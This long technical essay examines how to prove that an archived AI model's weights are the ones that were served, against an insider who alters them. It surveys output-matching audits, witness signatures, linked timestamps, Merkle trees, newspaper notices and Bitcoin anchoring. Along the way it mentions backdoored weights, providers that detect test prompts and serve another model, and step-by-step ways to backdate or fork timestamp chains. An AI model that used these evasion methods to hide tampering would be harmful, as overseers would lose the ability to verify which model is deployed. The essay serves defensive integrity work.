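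Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted some of the providers, but none confirmed or described a change. A company may have served several models under one name, so the witness's identity statement should specify both the model's name and the dates it was served.

If only the text survives, the evidence is weaker. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Asking the models what they were did not help much either, because they named their family and developer at best, and an instruction hidden from the user could make them claim to be something else.

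*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, extracts more information from text. It runs each response through the claimed model, measures how surprising the response is, adjusts for the temperature of the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain too surprising. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model had written a tenth of 200 responses, it detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, which is close to the archive problem, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, equally large and served by its developer. At ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected this substitute when it wrote a tenth of the responses, and detected it in only 7% of audits when it wrote a quarter.

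An altered archive differs from these tests because all the logged responses, not just some, would come from a model other than the one in the vault. That would give the auditor more evidence, but *API-TAIL* did not test this case, and the temperature adjustment could hide part of the difference.

The auditor needs outputs that the insider could not have fabricated, whichever statistical test is used. The keeper's logs may come from the altered weights, so transcripts that customers and researchers saved are better. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can recognize test questions and send them to a different model, so an auditor who collects fresh outputs before the model is retired should use ordinary prompts and inconspicuous accounts.

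A careful insider can also run the comparison first and keep adjusting the weights until they pass. No comparison will reveal a backdoor like ShadowLogic's unless its secret phrase occurs in the logs. Output matching is good at exposing a different or carelessly altered model, but hashes taken from the production servers are much stronger evidence when the insider is patient.

### Witnesses chosen by the digest

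A keeper that chooses its own witnesses can choose its friends. Haber and Stornetta's paper contains a scheme in which the digest does the choosing. It assumes a public directory of participants, each with an identification number and a signing key, and a pseudorandom generator G. This is a function that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. The keeper, whose own number is id, does the following:

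1. computes the reference digest y;
2. uses y as the seed, and reads the output as a list of k witnesses, G(y) = (id₁, id₂, …, idₖ);
3. sends y and id to each of them;
4. receives from each witness j a signed message sⱼ containing the time t, id and y;
5. keeps y, id and the k signatures as the timestamp.

A verifier recomputes G(y) to see who should have signed, then checks the signatures. The witnesses don't need to answer questions later, or even still exist.

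Suppose that in 2030 the keeper wants to backdate doctored weights to 2026. Honest witnesses will not sign the false date, so the keeper needs a digest that happens to select a panel of k corruptible ones. If a fraction e of the participants is corruptible, a random digest selects such a panel with probability eᵏ, so finding one takes about e⁻ᵏ tries. If a tenth of the participants are corruptible and the panel has 20 members, the keeper needs about 0.1⁻²⁰ = 10²⁰ tries. A large enough panel can make up for a mostly corruptible population. If nine tenths are corruptible and the panel has 500 members, the keeper needs about 0.9⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7.6 × 10²², tries.

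These numbers were safer in 1991 than they are now, especially against an AI developer. SHA-256 processes a file from start to finish, so the keeper can make its changes at the very end of the last weights file, save the state of the computation just before them, and redo only the last few steps for each try instead of rehashing a terabyte. If the keeper has 100,000 graphics processors that each make a billion tries a second, 10²⁰ tries take 12 days and 7.6 × 10²² take 24 years. To make the search as hard as finding a collision in SHA-256, which takes about 2¹²⁸ tries, the panel needs 39 members if a tenth are corruptible and about 840 if nine tenths are.

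Haber and Stornetta mention an extra safeguard, which is that the cheat also has to find a plausible document with a convenient digest. They point out that a fixed format makes this harder, since only about one in 128ᴺ of all possible N-byte strings is acceptable English. This obstacle largely disappears with model weights. In the common two-byte format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes its value by less than 1%, and a few such changes among a trillion weights have no noticeable effect. Choosing whether to flip the last bit of each of 76 weights gives 2⁷⁶ files, about 7.6 × 10²², all of them plausible copies of the model. The size of the panel therefore has to provide nearly all the security.

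Because some witnesses will not answer in practice, the paper allows a system to accept any k′ signatures out of k, though k must then be larger. If 15 of 20 signatures suffice and a tenth of the participants are corruptible, the search falls from 10²⁰ tries to about 10¹¹, which the processor above would finish in under two minutes. With the same three-quarters threshold, matching SHA-256's collision resistance takes more than 70 witnesses.

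The scheme also requires a verifier in 2030 to know who was in the directory in 2026. An insider who can pass off a false directory can fill it with accomplices. A witness whose old signing key leaks counts as corrupt from then on, even if the witness is honest.

For an archive, the bigger limitation is that these witnesses can confirm only that they received a digest, because scores of strangers answering requests over a network will not visit a data center to watch a terabyte of weights being hashed. They also cannot tell whether the keeper has registered a second digest, because a different panel may have signed it. Haber and Stornetta's other scheme, which links each timestamp to earlier ones, does not need so many witnesses at once.

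### A small panel with a threshold

The alternative is a short list of named organizations, announced before the archiving. The keeper might name seven, perhaps including a university, a national archive and an audit firm, and treat the digest as valid once five have signed. The keeper would have to corrupt five of them to fake a statement, and a genuine statement would be blocked only if at least three refused or were unavailable. Requiring all seven to sign would make faking harder, but a single bankruptcy or quarrel could then stop the archiving.

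If each organization independently had a one-in-ten chance of being corruptible, five or more of the seven would be corruptible about once in 5,700 cases. The keeper gets only one draw because the panel doesn't depend on the digest, so faster computers don't help, even though 5,700 is far smaller than 10²⁰. But the organizations may not be independent. If all seven rely on the keeper's grants or answer to one government, they may be corrupted together. The keeper also knows their names and has years to try to corrupt them. The panel should therefore come from several countries and have separate sources of funding, and someone other than the keeper should have a say in choosing it.

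A named panel is the better choice for most archives because its members can attend in person and can agree to sign only one digest for each model. Attending lets them hash the files and inspect the production servers, so they can sign computation and identity statements. If five of the seven members must sign, any two signing groups share at least three members. A keeper that wanted two valid digests would therefore need at least three organizations to break the one-digest rule, or only one if the threshold were four.

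Each member should leave the ceremony with a copy of everyone's signed statement. If five members later sign a false digest and backdate it, anyone who kept the copies can show that those five signed two contradictory statements. That would expose the fraud, although the signatures alone would not prove which statement came first.

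## Linking timestamps so that none can be backdated

Timestamping services are used to establish which of two signed statements came first. But users have to trust an ordinary service, because a dishonest one can sign any date. Linked timestamps leave a dishonest service much less choice of date, because each timestamp depends on the ones issued before it.

### What an ordinary timestamp proves

Many services follow RFC 3161, a standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The keeper sends the service a digest, never the weights, and the service returns a token that contains:

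- the digest and the name of the hash function;
- a serial number that the service uses only once;
- the time, sometimes with a margin of error;
- the service's signature over all of this.

The service checks only that the digest has the right length. The standard also forbids the service to identify the requester in the token. A keeper can therefore get tokens for an original and a doctored model on the same day, and neither token will show that the other exists.

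If the service is honest and guards its signing key, a token is a good anchor that takes very little effort. An insider who alters the weights in 2031 cannot produce a token for them dated 2026. But the service could write everything in the token at any time. In 2031 a dishonest service, or anyone who has stolen its key, can fill in H(W′), an unused serial number and a date in 2026, and sign a token that looks exactly like one from 2026. The standard also lets an organization run a service for its own internal use, and a keeper that did this would be vouching for itself.

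Adams and colleagues warn that once a key is compromised, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. An insider who has no use for a forged token may still benefit from a leak, because the real token from 2026 is no longer reliable evidence. As remedies, the standard suggests that the service keep a record of every token it issues or that the client get tokens from two services. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, goes a little further and gives every sealed file two independent kinds of attestation, because the two fail in different ways.

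At least one trusted signer has backdated what it signed. Browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that sign dated statements about which cryptographic key belongs to which website. Browsers were blocking certificates issued after January 1, 2016, if they used the aging hash function SHA-1. One authority, WoSign, kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after that date but dated them December 2015. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) called this the most serious of the company's failures.

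Mozilla estimated that WoSign had backdated at least 60 certificates, but it had cryptographic proof for only three. Those three were dated December but contained signed receipts from public certificate logs with dates after January 1, so the December dates had to be false. The evidence for the others was only circumstantial, because WoSign's signature was equally valid on a false date. A linking scheme puts evidence like those receipts into every timestamp.

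### How linking works

Haber and Stornetta proposed linking in the same 1991 paper as their randomly chosen witnesses. The service numbers the requests it receives. Request n comes from client idₙ at time tₙ and contains the digest yₙ. The service then does the following:

1. It assembles linking information from the previous request: Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).
2. It puts this into a certificate, Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), and sends the signed certificate to the client, who checks the time.
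3. After the next request arrives, it tells the client who made it, idₙ₊₁.

Each certificate contains the previous request's time, client and digest, and a hash of the previous linking information. That hash depends on all the earlier linking information, back to the first request. If anyone changed an old digest, the linking information in every later certificate would have to change too.

A challenger who doubts the keeper's certificate first checks the service's signature and confirms that the certificate contains the digest of the archived weights. The challenger then asks client idₙ₊₁ for its certificate and checks that the linking information in it contains yₙ and the hash of Lₙ. A challenger who is still suspicious can continue to client idₙ₊₂ and beyond, or work backward from the keeper's certificate, for as long as they like.

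The clients a challenger contacts have no connection with the keeper. They might be a hospital and a law firm that happened to send in documents at about the same time. The service keeps no records, so the check depends on these clients having kept their certificates. A second version of the scheme reduces this dependence by linking each certificate to the previous k requests instead of one. With k = 10, the challenger needs only one of the next ten clients to have kept a certificate.

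### Why a false date is hard to produce

An insider cannot make a certificate without the service's signature, so the interesting case is an insider who has the service's help.

Conspirators might try forward-dating, which means making a certificate today that bears a date in 2031. The certificate would have to contain the digest from the last request before that date, which nobody has submitted yet. This protection works only if the conspirators cannot predict or control future requests, as the blog Decentralized Thoughts points out. The keeper could plan every request if it were the service's only client.

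Backdating is the real danger to an archive, and the argument against it has four premises:

1. Any certificate dated 2026 must have a successor that contains its digest.
2. The service issued the real successors in 2026, and other clients hold them.
3. At least some of those clients kept their certificates and will show them honestly.
4. Nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, so nobody can fit a new digest into the chain while leaving the later certificates as they are.

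If all four hold, even a dishonest service cannot backdate a digest. Haber and Stornetta remark that this constraint does not depend on digital signatures. If someone steals the service's key in 2029, the thief can sign new certificates but cannot change the ones that other clients already have, a protection that an RFC 3161 token does not offer.

Suppose a keeper registers its reference digest y in June 2026 as request 48,210. Five years later, an executive has the weights retrained, which changes their digest to y′, and wants y′ to pass for the original digest.

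The executive could request a new certificate for y′, but an honest service would date it 2031. Writing y′ into the old certificate would invalidate its signature. Even if the service signed the changed certificate, client 48,211 would still have one that contains y. Bribing client 48,211 to accept a replacement would not be enough, because every later certificate contains a hash that depends on y. If the service received a hundred requests a day, the executive would have to replace more than 180,000 certificates.

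Destroying the keeper's certificate would not remove the evidence either. Client 48,211's certificate contains the keeper's identification number, the original digest and the time.

### Fabricated and forked chains

Haber and Stornetta concede that one attack remains. The service and the insider can prepare a false chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates." The conspirators start from a point in 2026, insert y′, and invent all the later requests. Every link passes the challenger's checks because they computed the whole chain themselves.

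Fabricating the certificates takes little computation. A service that receives one request a second issues about 158 million certificates in five years, and a computer that makes 10,000 signatures a second could fabricate them all in under four and a half hours. It is harder to find accomplices to answer when the challenger contacts the invented clients, although 20 accomplices can fool a challenger who gives up after 20 calls.

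A few years later, Just (1998), in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, found an attack that needs no accomplices besides the service. Applied to an archive, it goes like this:

1. From 2026 on, the keeper regularly registers meaningless digests. One of them is request j + 1, and an honest client made request j.
2. In 2031 the service gives the keeper a second certificate with the number j + 1. It contains y′, has a date in 2026, and links back to client j's genuine certificate.
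3. The service links new requests to this false certificate.

A challenger who works backward from the false certificate reaches client j, who was correctly told in 2026 that the next request came from the keeper. This is consistent with the certificate. Working forward, the challenger finds genuine clients from 2031. Everyone the challenger speaks to in either direction is honest, except the keeper.

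The fork leaves traces. Two consecutive certificates on the false branch are dated 2026 and 2031, which should make a challenger suspicious, but the scheme sets no limit on such gaps. A challenger could also find that no path connects a certificate from the original branch to the false branch, but would have to know whom to ask for that certificate. Linking each certificate to k predecessors doesn't prevent the attack, because the keeper can register k meaningless digests in a row.

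Even a challenger who discovers both branches may not be able to tell which is genuine. The service can disown either one, as Just notes, by claiming that someone stole its key. Both branches are internally consistent, so the evidence has to come from outside. Suppose the challenger has a reliable copy of one value from the true chain, taken soon after the keeper registered y. To pass as genuine, a chain containing y′ would have to lead to that same value, which would require a hash collision. A newspaper notice could supply the copy. According to Just, the scheme is insecure without such publication.

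A different approach is to make false chains slow to build. *Witnessd* (2026), a system for proving how a document was created, puts a verifiable delay function between checkpoints. Each step of this computation depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up, but anyone can check the result quickly. *Witnessd* squares a large number about a million times in succession, and checking the result takes only 40 operations.

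If a timestamping service ran such a computation continuously, fabricating five years of its history would take about five years on similar hardware. An insider with a processor five times as fast would need one year, which an executive planning ahead might accept. The delay makes fabrication harder but doesn't replace an outside record, and *Witnessd* also sends its hashes to outside timestamping services.

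### A chain that only the developer holds

Some proposals for AI systems use hash chains inside a single company, where there are no other clients to hold the neighboring certificates. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, describes a "Merkle Weight Chain" for models that keep learning while they are in use. Let Wₜ be the weights after update t and Bₜ the data used in that update. Then

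```
h₀ = H(W₀)
hₜ = H(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(Bₜ))
```

The latest hash is called the tip. Nagaraj gives a proof that changing the weights at any step changes every hash from that step on, and concludes that a validator needs to verify only the tip.

To demonstrate this, the paper builds a ten-step chain for a toy model with 24 weights. A simulated adversary adds 0.01 to the weights at step 3 and recomputes the chain from there. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 change, so the new tip doesn't match the original.

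The mismatch is visible only because the experiment kept the original tip for comparison. The proof also relies on a validator who holds that tip. If only the developer holds the chain, an insider can recompute it as the simulated adversary did and then save the new tip over the old one. The recomputed chain is internally consistent, so chaining adds only a few more hashes to the ordinary rewriting attack.

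Nagaraj's full design avoids this by sending hashes to a record that the validator controls. The developer then needs the validator's help to rewrite the chain, but if the validator agrees, nobody else can object. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) argues that an append-only log of AI agents' actions can show tampering, but that people still have to trust the operator if the log runs within the operator's own domain.

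The formula has another weakness, even with an independent validator. Checking hₜ requires the complete weights from step t, and the paper says that storing the weights from every step is infeasible. If nobody kept W₄, nobody can check that h₄ follows from h₃. An insider could then alter W₃, replace h₃, and leave h₄ and all later hashes unchanged, and a validator who held only the tip would not detect the change.

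To fix this, the formula can use the digest of the weights instead of the weights themselves, so that hₜ = H(H(Wₜ) ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(Bₜ)). The developer can then keep every digest, at 32 bytes each, and anyone who has the digests can check the whole chain.

### A million digests under one root

Following a linked chain is slow. If a trustworthy value appears only once in every million certificates, a challenger may have to check nearly a million links to reach it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. The service collects the digests that arrive during a fixed period, called a round, builds a tree over them, and publishes only the root.

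They compare this to a tournament. Most documents are too dull to publicize individually, but the public can take note of a single winner, and each player can prove they took part by remembering a short list of opponents. In the tree, a document's opponents are the hashes combined with its own hash on the way to the root.

With a million digests in the round, the keeper stores a path of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each (640 bytes in total), plus 20 bits to show whether each hash goes on the left or the right. A verifier follows this path from the reference digest to the publicized root, just as for a single file in an archive's Merkle tree. The verifier needs to trust only their copy of the root, and doesn't need to contact other clients or trust the service's signature.

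Services usually link the rounds as well. Decentralized Thoughts describes how the service hashes each new root together with the previous round's value, so that every published value also fixes all earlier rounds. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995.

A company can combine this method with an internal chain. Bayer and colleagues suggest that a business could link its own accounting records and send the last value of each period to an outside service. A keeper could do the same with its archive, adding one link for each retired model.

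The 640-byte path needs protection too. An insider cannot forge a path from y′ to the root, but can delete the path from y, and then nobody can connect the original digest to the publicized value. With linked certificates, the next client holds a copy of the keeper's digest, but in a tree only the client with the neighboring leaf does. The keeper should give the path to its archival witnesses as soon as the round closes, and they should check it the same day, while the service can still correct a mistake.

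The theory also has a gap. Buldas and Saarepera observed in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes* (2004) that people assumed such schemes were secure as long as the hash function was collision-resistant, but nobody had published a rigorous proof. The existing definition of security overlooked attackers who prepare in advance. A dishonest service might publish a specially computed value in place of an honest root and, when a new document appeared years later, look for a path from that document to the value.

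They showed that standard proof techniques cannot rule out this attack from collision resistance alone. This does not mean that anyone can carry it out against SHA-256, and the attack fails if the hash function behaves like a random one, as cryptographers often assume. But they proved a slightly stricter scheme secure, in which the service fixes the permitted shapes of the path before it starts and verifiers reject any other shape. The proof gives practical assurance only for digests longer than about 400 bits, so SHA-512 would be the better choice.

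An archive can adopt the stricter check simply by specifying that a valid path has exactly 20 steps. This also blocks a simpler attack, in which an insider who has a doctored model ready in 2026 submits H(y ‖ y′) as if it were a single digest and later shows a 21-step path to prove that either y or y′ was in the tree. The check does not prove that the keeper registered only one digest, because the insider could still submit y and y′ as two separate leaves.

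### Which digest came first

A tree shows that a digest belongs to a round, but not when in the round it arrived. Buldas, Laud and colleagues criticized tree schemes for this in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* (1998). The service arranges the leaves, so anyone who wants to know which of two documents in the same round came first has to trust the service unconditionally. A service can make its rounds so short that the order hardly matters, as one commercial system did with one-second rounds. But short rounds contain few requests, which makes each timestamp expensive.

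For most archives this is a minor problem, because an executive who alters the weights in 2031 gains nothing from uncertainty about the order of events on one day in 2026. The order matters when a keeper has registered two digests in the same round and only the first one counts under the rules.

Their own scheme keeps a single chain, which preserves the order, and adds shortcuts. Each timestamp contains the hash of the one just before it and the hash of one other earlier timestamp, whose number is f(n):

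```
Lₙ = H( H(n, yₙ), Lₙ₋₁, L_f(n) )

n       4   5   6   7   8   9   10   11   12   13   14   15
f(n)    3   4   3   0   7   8    7   10   11   10    7    0
```

To confirm that request 4 came before request 14, a verifier can follow the hashes back from timestamp 14. Timestamp 14 contains the hash of timestamp 7, which contains the hash of 6, and the links continue through 5 to 4. This takes four steps, while a simple chain would take ten. Buldas and colleagues prove that for timestamps numbered below 2ᵏ, with k greater than 2, the shortest path between any two never exceeds 3k − 5 steps, so any two of a million timestamps are at most 55 steps apart.

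The service also returns a signed copy of n and Lₙ immediately, before the round ends, so it cannot reorder the requests afterward without contradicting its own receipts. The proof can be larger than in a tree, however. By the paper's formula, a timestamp in a chain of a million can take up to about 3,840 bytes, six times as much, but this is still tiny compared with a terabyte of weights.

Like the tree schemes, binary linking needs regular publication. Buldas and colleagues point out that anyone can produce a false chain, so two documents with matching timestamps prove nothing by themselves.

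### Which dates a timestamp puts on the weights

Linking places the moment of timestamping between the previous request and the next, but it doesn't set an earliest date for the weights. A timestamp shows only that the digest existed "no later than" the time of the anchor, as Brömme puts it. The weights might have been years old by then, or an insider might have altered them that morning. Haber and Stornetta say that no method can do better if any amount of time can pass between making a document and timestamping it.

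An archive most needs the latest possible date, because somebody who alters the weights in 2031 would have to show that the altered version already existed in 2026, which they cannot do.

Proving an earliest date requires including something that nobody could have predicted before then. For example, the keeper could add the service's latest root to the manifest before hashing it. This would prove that someone completed the manifest after that root appeared, but the weights listed in it could still be older.

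The technique is more useful for the witnesses' signed statements. Buldas and colleagues describe how to establish both the earliest and the latest time a signature could have been made. The signer timestamps a random number, includes that timestamp in the document, signs the document, and then timestamps the signature. The signing must have happened between the two timestamps. Witnesses at an archiving ceremony in 2026 could get the first timestamp in the morning and the second in the afternoon. If five of them were persuaded in 2031 to sign a different digest, they could reuse the morning timestamp, but they could not get a timestamp from that afternoon for the new signatures.

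## Publishing the hash where the archive's keeper has no control

A linked chain of timestamps needs at least one value that its operator cannot replace. Printing a value from the chain in a newspaper meets this need. The keeper of an archive can also have the reference digest itself printed. Both methods work because so many unrelated parties keep copies of the newspaper that nobody can realistically recall or alter them all.

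### The hash in the Sunday paper

Bayer and colleagues suggested in 1992 that a timestamping system could advertise one value a day in a newspaper, where it would "end up indefinitely on library microfilm." Surety, which began selling linked timestamps in 1995, adopted a weekly version. According to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*, Surety builds a Merkle tree over the week's values and publishes the root as a paid advertisement in the Sunday New York Times.

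According to Surety's *Long-Term and Independent Proof of Record Integrity*, a customer can check a timestamp using only the certificate and the printed value. The company expects the values to remain available because archives worldwide, including the Library of Congress, keep the newspaper.

Scott Stornetta, one of the inventors, says in *The Blockchain Was Invented For NFTs, Not Currency* (Bailey, 2024) that these libraries store the hashes without knowing it. To change one value, somebody would have to get into every library and alter its copy. When Bailey called this tamper-proof, Stuart Haber, the other inventor, objected that it was only tamper-evident. Anyone can alter one copy of the newspaper, but a challenger can reveal the change by comparing it with another copy.

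Suppose a keeper registers its reference digest with Surety on a Wednesday in June 2026. An executive who ordered the weights altered in 2031 could print a convincing fake of the newspaper page from the Sunday after registration, with a different value, but a challenger could expose it by checking a library's copy. Surety could still rewrite that week's records until the paper went to press, so the notice fixes the date only to within a few days, which is precise enough for an archive.

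Surety's undated page describes the weekly notice in the present tense. The inventors said in 2021 that the notices were still appearing, and a photo caption in Bailey's February 2024 interview called the chain "still running strong today." A keeper that wants to rely on the notice should first check for it in a current Sunday paper.

The keeper could also buy its own notice. The New York Times (2019) classified advertising rate card had a category for "Public and Commercial Notices". Buying a separate notice costs more than sharing Surety's, but the digest itself appears in print, so nobody needs a certificate or a path of hashes to connect the printed value to the archive.

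The keeper's notice should name the company, the model, the archiving date, the hash function and what the keeper hashed, so that a reader can understand it without other sources. The legal blog Letters Blogatory describes coming across Surety's advertisement, which contained two strings of apparently random characters, and wondering whether it was a message to a spy. The blogger had to visit Surety's website to find out what the strings meant, and that website may be gone by 2060. The notice should also print the digest in hexadecimal, because Surety's notation, base64, uses both capital and small letters, and a small l is hard to tell from a capital I on worn microfilm.

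The strength of a newspaper notice also depends on how libraries keep newspapers. If a thousand libraries replace their paper and microfilm with subscriptions to one company's database, they all rely on that company's copy. Decentralized Thoughts points out that Surety's scheme also assumes every reader sees the same version of the newspaper. Large papers print several editions, so the notice should run in the national one, as Stornetta says Surety's does.

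### Independence depends on control

Publishing the digest in several places protects it only if the places are independent. Two places are independent with respect to a particular insider if that insider cannot change or delete the entry in both, either personally or by ordering someone else to do it. A company's code repository and its social media account are not independent with respect to an administrator who can reset both passwords.

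To apply this test, the keeper can list, for each venue, everyone who can edit or delete the entry, recover the account, or instruct someone who can. If the same person is on the lists for two venues, those venues count as one against that person. The chief executive will be on the list for every account the company owns, so those accounts count as a single venue against the chief executive.

Deletion matters as much as editing, because a keeper can delete a post from its own account and leave only other people's copies as evidence. Those copies may not prove the date, since somebody could make a screenshot in 2031 and claim that it dates from 2026. The writer Gwern remarks that a person who publishes a hash on Twitter or a blog to prove a date "now has two problems of timestamping."

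If another organization's server copies the keeper's page every night, the copy is useful only if the server keeps old versions and the keeper cannot remove them. When an insider changes the digest on Monday, the server's latest copy will have the changed digest by Tuesday.

Servers with different names may also share a machine. When the timestamping service OpenTimestamps opened in 2016, it listed four public servers, but Todd, the Bitcoin developer who created it, explained in a footnote that they ran on two machines. This did not compromise the timestamps, since none of the servers could forge one, but it meant that the four servers gave users only two backups.

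Relying on many separate copies has a longer history in digital preservation. The peer-to-peer system LOCKSS is named after the motto "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe." One of its developers writes on DSHR's Blog (2025) that running it for a few years taught the team how hard decentralization is online.

### Two breaches that a second copy exposed

Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Many customers' systems automatically downloaded and ran a script from the company. In 2021 an attacker altered this script to also collect data from those systems, including any passwords and keys stored in their settings.

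Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) describes how an attacker found a key to the company's Google cloud storage inside a software package it had published, and used the key to change a script that customers downloaded from that storage. Codecov also listed the script's SHA-256 hash on GitHub, where the storage key did not work. On April 1 a customer computed the hash of the downloaded script, saw that it differed from the one on GitHub, and told the company.

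The alterations began on January 31, according to CNCF's *Compromise of Codecov Bash Uploader tool*, so anyone could have found the mismatch at any time in the two months before somebody reported it. Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to make the comparison.

In 2016, attackers broke into the website of the Linux Mint operating system and changed the download link. Early accounts disagreed on whether they had also changed the published checksum. Project leader Clement Lefebvre indicated that they had. When a reader asked in the comments under Linux Mint's notice of the break-in what the attack had affected, Lefebvre named "the MD5 and the links pointing to the mirrors" (MD5 is the hash function the project used for its checksums). Help Net Security's *Linux Mint hack* also reports that the attacker changed the checksum. Another commenter had the impression that only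 the links were different, so the false checksum may not have been on the page the whole time.

Changing the checksum did not hide the fraud, because the project's checksums were in many places. Lefebvre wrote that people noticed it quickly because they could find checksums that contradicted each other. The project announced the break-in on the day it happened. When a reader asked how anyone could trust the checksums in the announcement, Lefebvre referred them to a copy on a server run by HEAnet, Ireland's academic network.

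In both cases an unaltered hash survived where the attacker couldn't reach it. The Linux fraud lasted a day and the Codecov fraud lasted two months. A likely reason is that more people compared hashes in the Linux case, since Linux users often check a download before they install it, while Codecov's customers let a machine fetch the script. Nobody downloads an archived model, so a mismatch could go unnoticed for decades unless somebody is assigned to look for it.

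The incidents are weaker evidence about insiders. A Codecov employee with access to both the storage and the GitHub account could have changed the script and the hash together, so keeping them in separate places gave no protection against that employee. At Linux Mint, somebody in charge of the master copy could have sent false files and checksums to the mirrors as a routine update. Both organizations also wanted to know the truth. Codecov acted on the customer's message immediately, but if its leadership had ordered the change, the message would have gone to the people responsible for it.

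### Anchoring a digest in Bitcoin

The hash can be published in Bitcoin's blockchain, a public ledger that neither the keeper nor any publisher runs. Many thousands of computers record the digital currency's transactions in this ledger. About every ten minutes, the network adds a block of transactions. Each block begins with an 80-byte header that includes the time, the Merkle root of the block's transactions and the hash of the previous header.

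The network accepts a block only if the hash of its header is below a very low threshold. Participants called miners search for such a header by trial and error, and the one who finds it earns new bitcoins. The hash of block 968,666, from September 26, 2026, begins with 19 hexadecimal zeros. Finding a hash like that takes about 16¹⁹, or 7.6 × 10²², tries, which the miners together, using specialized chips, can make in ten minutes.

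This protects the date, because an insider who wanted to backdate doctored weights from 2031 to 2026 would have to put the weights' digest into a 2026 block, which would change that block's header and break the link from the next one. They would then have to redo the search for that block and about 263,000 later ones, and persuade everyone who holds the original headers to discard them. A majority of the miners acting together would have the best chance of rewriting recent blocks. Haber told Bailey that economic forces push Bitcoin toward centralization, so this risk is not negligible, but it falls quickly as a block gets older.

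OpenTimestamps turns this into a timestamping service. A proof is a list of operations that lead from a file to a block header, and anyone can repeat them. Todd's example is a text file that contains the words "Hello World!":

```
1. SHA-256 of the file                        03ba204e...
2. RIPEMD-160 of that digest                  1df8859e...
3. add the surrounding bytes of the Bitcoin
   transaction and hash twice                 the transaction's hash
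4. add a neighboring hash and hash twice,
   11 times in all                            007ee445...
5. compare with the Merkle root in the
   header of block 358,391                    match
```

Step 2 uses RIPEMD-160, another hash function with a shorter output. The transaction in step 3 is an ordinary Bitcoin payment that contains the file's shortened digest. The 11 rounds in step 4 climb the block's Merkle tree, which can hold up to 2,048 transactions in 11 levels. The block's header is timestamped 15:41:18 UTC on May 28, 2015, so the file existed by then.

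The verifier needs the file, the proof and a trustworthy copy of the header, usually from a computer running the Bitcoin software. Miners set the time in the header, within limits the network enforces. Todd thinks that time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

An archive should avoid step 2 because it shortens the digest to 160 bits. An insider who prepares an original and a doctored version in advance then needs only about 2⁸⁰ tries to find a pair with the same digest. Todd's newer examples use SHA-256 for this step instead.

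The newer proofs also start with a few extra steps, because a separate payment for every file would be expensive. OpenTimestamps collects all the digests that arrive within a second into a Merkle tree, and a "calendar" server combines the roots of many such trees into one Bitcoin transaction. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four default calendars, which are free, require no registration and depend on donations.

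The calendar returns an unfinished proof in about a second. The rest becomes available once the transaction is in a block, which can take a few hours. Until the user downloads the rest, a verifier has to get it from the calendar. A keeper should therefore complete the proof the same day and give copies to its archival witnesses. The calendars' operators promise to keep finished proofs indefinitely, but a volunteer service may not last. OpenTimestamps once put timestamps for the whole Internet Archive on a web page, and the Mastodon user verpcr later noted that the page was still down after more than five years.

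### What the blockchain leaves open

In *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*, Todd imagines bribing or coercing one of the Internet Archive's system administrators to plant a forged document with an upload date years in the past. The Internet Archive project timestamped about 750 million files to make such forgeries detectable. The administrator could still plant the forgery, but it would lack the timestamp that all the other files from that period have.

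A keeper can get the same benefit by timestamping every model on the day it enters the archive. If the keeper does this only occasionally, an executive can explain a missing timestamp as an oversight, but a missing timestamp on the forty-first model, when the first forty all have one, warrants an investigation.

Todd used SHA-1 digests for these timestamps because the library offered nothing stronger, although SHA-1 is no longer collision-resistant. He argues that this is good enough against a forger who arrives later. But it would not protect an archive of weights against an insider who prepares the weights before they are archived.

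A Bitcoin timestamp also doesn't prove that a digest is the only one timestamped for a model. Todd notes that a person can timestamp two conflicting statements and later reveal only the convenient one. OpenTimestamps makes this easy to hide because it mixes a random value into each digest and hashes it again. As a result, nobody can tell from the blockchain how many digests a keeper has anchored for one model. Public append-only logs address this problem more directly.

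The method works at almost any scale. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) reports that two researchers anchored 339 billion web page snapshots in Bitcoin in September 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, which has copied large parts of the web for 18 years. If a keeper published a digest on its website and Common Crawl captured the page, a challenger can now prove that the snapshot existed by September 26, 2026. The proof does not show that the snapshot existed on the day it was captured, so for a page from 2020 the challenger still has to trust Common Crawl's records for the six years in between.

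### Comparing the venues

| Venue | Who can change an entry | Who keeps copies | What fixes the date | How a later reader finds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | nobody, once it is in print | readers and libraries | the date of the issue | by the date of the issue | an advertisement |
| Public code host | the account's owner and the host | the host and anyone who cloned the repository | the host's records | by the repository's address | free |
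| Web archive | the archive's staff | the archive | the archive's record of the capture | by the original web address | free |
| Official register | the agency | the agency and any republishers | the filing date | by the keeper's name | fees and legal work |
| Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps | nobody, short of a majority of miners | everyone who runs a full copy | the block's time, to within a day | with the proof file | free |

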